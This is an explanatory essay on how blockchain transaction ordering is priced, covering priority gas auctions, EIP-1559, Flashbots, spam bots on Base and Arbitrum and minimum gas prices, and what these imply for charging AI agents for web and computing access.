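The order of transactions matters because one can change the result of the next. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) describes a case from November 2018 in which someone offered to buy an obscure token at ten times its market price, probably because of a typing error. A bot could buy the tokens for 0.14 ether (Ethereum's currency) and sell them for 0.93, gaining 0.79 ether (about $267). It could put both trades in one transaction that cancelled itself if either trade failed, so it risked only the fee.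 But only the first transaction to reach the offer would succeed.

### Bidding by the second

Miners, who assembled Ethereum's blocks at the time, had a reason to put the transactions with the highest gas price first. Pending transactions were public, and a sender could replace its own with a copy that offered a higher gas price. Bots that wanted the same trade therefore kept outbidding one another until the next block appeared. Daian and colleagues call this a priority gas auction.

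Two bots competed for the mispriced tokens, starting their bids at about 25 gwei per unit of gas (a gwei is a billionth of an ether). One made 42 bids in 13.4 seconds and the other made 43 in 12.1 seconds. The next block contained their bids from around the five-second mark, 134.02 and 133.76 gwei. The winner paid a fee of about $5 to make $267. The loser paid about $1.50, because its transaction also entered the block but failed because the offer was gone.

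The bots hadn't detected that the contest was over, and they went on to bid as much as 8,856 gwei. At that price, the winning transaction would have cost about 1 ether, more than the prize. The bid could still make sense, because winning with it would have left the bot 0.21 ether worse off, while losing with the bot's previous bid of 7,701 gwei would have cost it about 0.26 ether.

Most opportunities attracted only one bot. When bots competed, they increasingly raised their bids by the smallest step the most common software allowed, 12.5%, which kept prices lower for both sides. The typical winner kept about 65% of what its trade earned. Other users got nothing from these contests but had to pay more to get into the same blocks.

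### A price that follows demand

Until 2021, every sender on Ethereum paid what it bid, as Roughgarden (2020) explains in an analysis of the planned reform. Users had to guess how much would get their transactions into a block. The reform, which took effect on 5 August 2021, split the price into a base fee that is the same for everyone in a block and an optional tip for the block's producer. The network destroys the base fee, so block producers can't profit by filling blocks with their own transactions to push it up.

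The base fee changes after every block:

next base fee = base fee × (1 + ⅛ × (gas used − target) ÷ target)

A block can hold up to twice the target. A full block therefore raises the base fee by one eighth, and an empty one lowers it by one eighth. If the base fee starts at 20 gwei, three full blocks in a row raise it to 22.5, then 25.3, then 28.5. This is an increase of about 42% (1.125³ ≈ 1.424) in 36 seconds, at Ethereum's current pace of one block every 12 seconds. A tenfold increase would take 20 full blocks, or four minutes.

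The spare room in each block also helps with bursts. Suppose a burst of transactions would have filled ten blocks under the old limit. An urgent transaction would have had to compete with the burst for all ten. A participant in *EIP-1559*, the reform's discussion thread, worked out that there would now be about five double-sized blocks with a rising fee, then about five blocks with a falling fee. An urgent transaction can get in immediately during the second half if its sender pays the temporarily higher fee.

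*Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559* (2022) cites Roughgarden's conclusion that no fee mechanism can substantially lower fees on a crowded network, though EIP-1559 should make fees and waiting times less erratic. The base fee only gets a transaction into a block, so bots that want to be at the front still have to pay for their position.

### Auctions out of public view

Flashbots, a research and development organisation, moved much of this bidding to a private channel. Bots sent Flashbots groups of transactions with sealed bids. The winning group went to the top of the block, and the losing bots paid no gas because their transactions never reached the chain.

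This helped ordinary users. *A Flash(bot) in the Pan* (2022) reports that public gas prices fell, probably because bots and other users were no longer bidding against each other. It also reports that the bots' payments rose sharply, since a bot that can't see its rivals' bids has to bid high to avoid being outbid. The effect on bidders is disputed, though. *Maximal Extractable Value in Decentralized Finance* (2024) cites experiments in which sealed bids were lower on average than open ones.

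The private channel also made the contest harder to study. According to *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024), Flashbots let anyone look up the winning transactions but not the discarded ones, so outsiders could no longer see how many bots had tried or what they had offered. Bidders had to trust the channel's operators not to leak their trades.

Specialist companies called builders now assemble most of Ethereum's blocks and bid to have them chosen. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (2026) reports that this system accounted for more than 92.5% of blocks by December 2025. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) puts the share of the three largest builders at 85.9%. Their lead tends to sustain itself because some senders give their transactions to only one builder, usually one that already wins often, and those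 transactions help it win again.

### When trying costs almost nothing

Much trading has moved to cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, such as Base, Optimism and Arbitrum. On these networks, a single operator called the sequencer orders transactions and keeps them private until it has done so. This privacy protects users from bots that would trade ahead of them, but bots also learn of profitable trades too late. Bots therefore send transactions without knowing whether they will be profitable. Each transaction checks prices on many exchanges as it runs, trades if it finds a profit, and otherwise stops.

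Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* describes a bot on Base that failed about 350 times for each success. One successful trade earned it 12 cents before a 2-cent fee. If that trade was typical, the bot could afford at most 0.03 cents per failure. The bot used about 132 million gas per success, roughly 650 times what the trade itself needed.

Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* that such bots used 51% of the gas on Base and 55% on Optimism in the first quarter of 2025, but paid only 23% and 17% of the fees. Flashbots estimated similar shares of gas (56% and 57%) but lower shares of fees (14% and 9%), probably because it counted only the attempts that led to no trade. On Arbitrum, the bots used just 7% of the gas. Arbitrum's minimum gas price may not fully explain this, because the network also produced blocks faster and processed transactions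 in order of arrival.

Extra capacity did little for other users at first. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Base's throughput grew from 15 million to 26 million gas a second, but failed attempts by bots took almost all of the increase. Flashbots concludes that such bots have become the main limit on blockchain growth, which seems too strong because ordinary use of Base began to grow along with capacity after February. Flashbots also develops the kind of auction it recommends as the solution.

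### What a minimum price achieved

*Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) explains the flood with a model in which bots keep joining until the average attempt only breaks even. The number of attempts is then roughly the total profit available divided by the cost of one attempt. If bots compete for $100 of trading profit an hour and an attempt costs 0.01 cents, they will make about a million attempts an hour. At one cent each, they will make about 10,000. In the model, the bots' share of a growing network levels off.

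Base tested this when it introduced a minimum gas price in December 2025 and raised it four times. The table compares average daily gas use after each step with the average over an equally long period before it. Flashbots' example bot used 132 million gas for each success, and the second column shows what that amount would cost at each minimum price if one ether is worth $2,900.

| Minimum price (gwei) | Cost of 132 million gas | Change in gas used by speculative bots | Change in other gas |
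|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002, from 5 December | $0.08 | −40% | +9% |
| 0.0005, from 18 December | $0.19 | −55% | +19% |
| 0.001, from 23 January | $0.38 | +104% | −6% |
| 0.002, from 3 February | $0.77 | +48% | −6% |
| 0.005, from 20 February | $1.91 | −20% | −3% |

The example bot, which earned 12 cents per success, would have started losing money at the second step. An ordinary trade using 200,000 gas would have cost only about 0.3 cents even at the highest minimum. The bots' share of gas fell from 27% before the first step to about 10% at the end of February, and mostly stayed below 10% until June.

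The increases in the third and fourth rows show that the price was not the only influence. Wang and colleagues suggest that volatile markets may have created more profitable trades at that time. Arbitrum doubled its minimum price in January 2026. Under the simple model, this should have halved the number of attempts, but the bots' gas use fell by only 23% over the next 90 days, while other gas use fell by 16%.

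Reducing capacity was a less targeted remedy. When Base cut its gas target from 70 million to 50 million in June 2025, the bots used 34% less gas over the next 30 days, but everyone else used 24% less.

### Selling priority by the minute or the millisecond

In April 2025, Arbitrum began to auction a fast lane for one minute at a time, while everyone else's transactions waited an extra 200 milliseconds. *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Torres, 2025), which uses data up to April 2026, found that three firms won 99.74% of the auctions. One small trader explained on Arbitrum's forum that the minute is always worth more to a firm with more capital, because it can make more trades in that time.

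The fast lane did not prevent waste either. About 30% of the transactions sent through it failed, and the average winner used it in only 11% of the blocks during the minute it had won. In February 2026, the two largest bidders began buying access one trade at a time from a reseller, Kairos. With less competition for whole minutes, the average price of a minute fell from $10–$30 to less than $6.

Offchain Labs (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*, proposed that Arbitrum's token holders replace the fast lane with bids on individual transactions. The new system went live on 23 September, according to Arbitrum's *Upgrade notice for ArbOS 61*. In each round of 125 milliseconds, the sequencer takes the transactions with the highest tips first. To stop the rest from waiting indefinitely, it then ranks each one as if its tip had risen by a quarter of the lowest successful tip. The sender doesn't pay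 for this increase. If the lowest successful tip stays the same, a transaction that offers no tip matches it after four rounds, or half a second.

Base had already split its two-second auction into ten 200-millisecond auctions in July 2025. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili, 2026) compares competitive bots with equally active accounts that did not compete, and estimates that the change reduced the bots' tips by 59%. One reason is that prices have less time to drift apart in a shorter interval, so there is less to win. But lower tips did not necessarily mean less waste. Failed transactions on Base rose from 7.8% to 11.4% of the total, although the researchers could not tell whether the shorter auctions caused the increase. Speculative bots still used 27% of Base's gas just before the minimum price took effect.

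### The case for a price, and against it

Charging for priority gives users a reason to claim it only when going first is worth the money, as does the higher price of urgent jobs on Google's Borg. Charging for each attempt also discourages attempts that will probably fail.

But what people will pay depends on their wealth as well as their urgency. Suppose one agent is rebooking a stranded traveller who can spend $2 on priority, and another works for a company that would pay $5 to save a minute. The company's agent goes first, even if the traveller has far more to lose by waiting. A boost for waiting, like Arbitrum's, limits how long the traveller can stay at the back, but it would do little for someone who needs the last seat on a flight.

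Selling priority also gives the seller an interest in congestion. Arbitrum's fast lane was worth buying partly because the sequencer delayed everyone else. Ethereum destroys the base fee, which removes this incentive for that part of the price but not for tips. Daian and colleagues warned that profits from ordering could lead miners to rewrite recent blocks to take the money themselves. A website that sold faster access would also be tempted, though less strongly, to keep its free service slow, because that would bring it more paying customers.

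Base's experience suggests that a very low price can be a poor compromise. Users still had to pay it, but it was too small to discourage bots that tried hundreds of times for a few cents. A modest minimum price discouraged the bots more than extra capacity had, and it cost ordinary users very little.

### Prices for web access and computing

Pricing works on a blockchain because no transaction runs without a fee. Cloud providers can charge the same way, but websites often can't, because they can't reliably tell agents from human visitors.

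Even when an agent can't avoid paying, a fee's effect depends on how it is charged. A booking site that charged only for completed bookings would leave searches free, and searches may cause most of the load. The agent would also need to see the current price before it sent a request, and know how much its user was willing to pay to avoid a delay. If thousands of similar agents all waited for the price to fall below one cent, they might return together when it did, so a limit on accepted requests would still be necessary.

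Ethereum's formula would also be too slow for some failures. During GitHub's outage in August, token requests rose about tenfold. A service that used the same formula to recalculate its price every second would need about 20 seconds to raise the price tenfold, and would have to refuse the excess requests until then. The price would not have stopped the editor's faulty retry loop, which didn't take price into account and would just have kept running up charges.

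Some wasteful requests are easier to prevent than to charge for. Flashbots proposes letting bots see pending transactions inside secure hardware that stops them from misusing the information, so that they can look for trades without filling blocks with failed attempts. A fully booked restaurant could more simply notify agents when a table becomes free. If 1,000 agents check its website every second for a cancellation, they send 3.6 million requests an hour for perhaps one table, whereas notifying them all takes 1,000 messages. Once notified, the agents would all ask for the table at once, so the restaurant would have to choose between them by auction or, if it did not want to favour the richest customer, by lottery.
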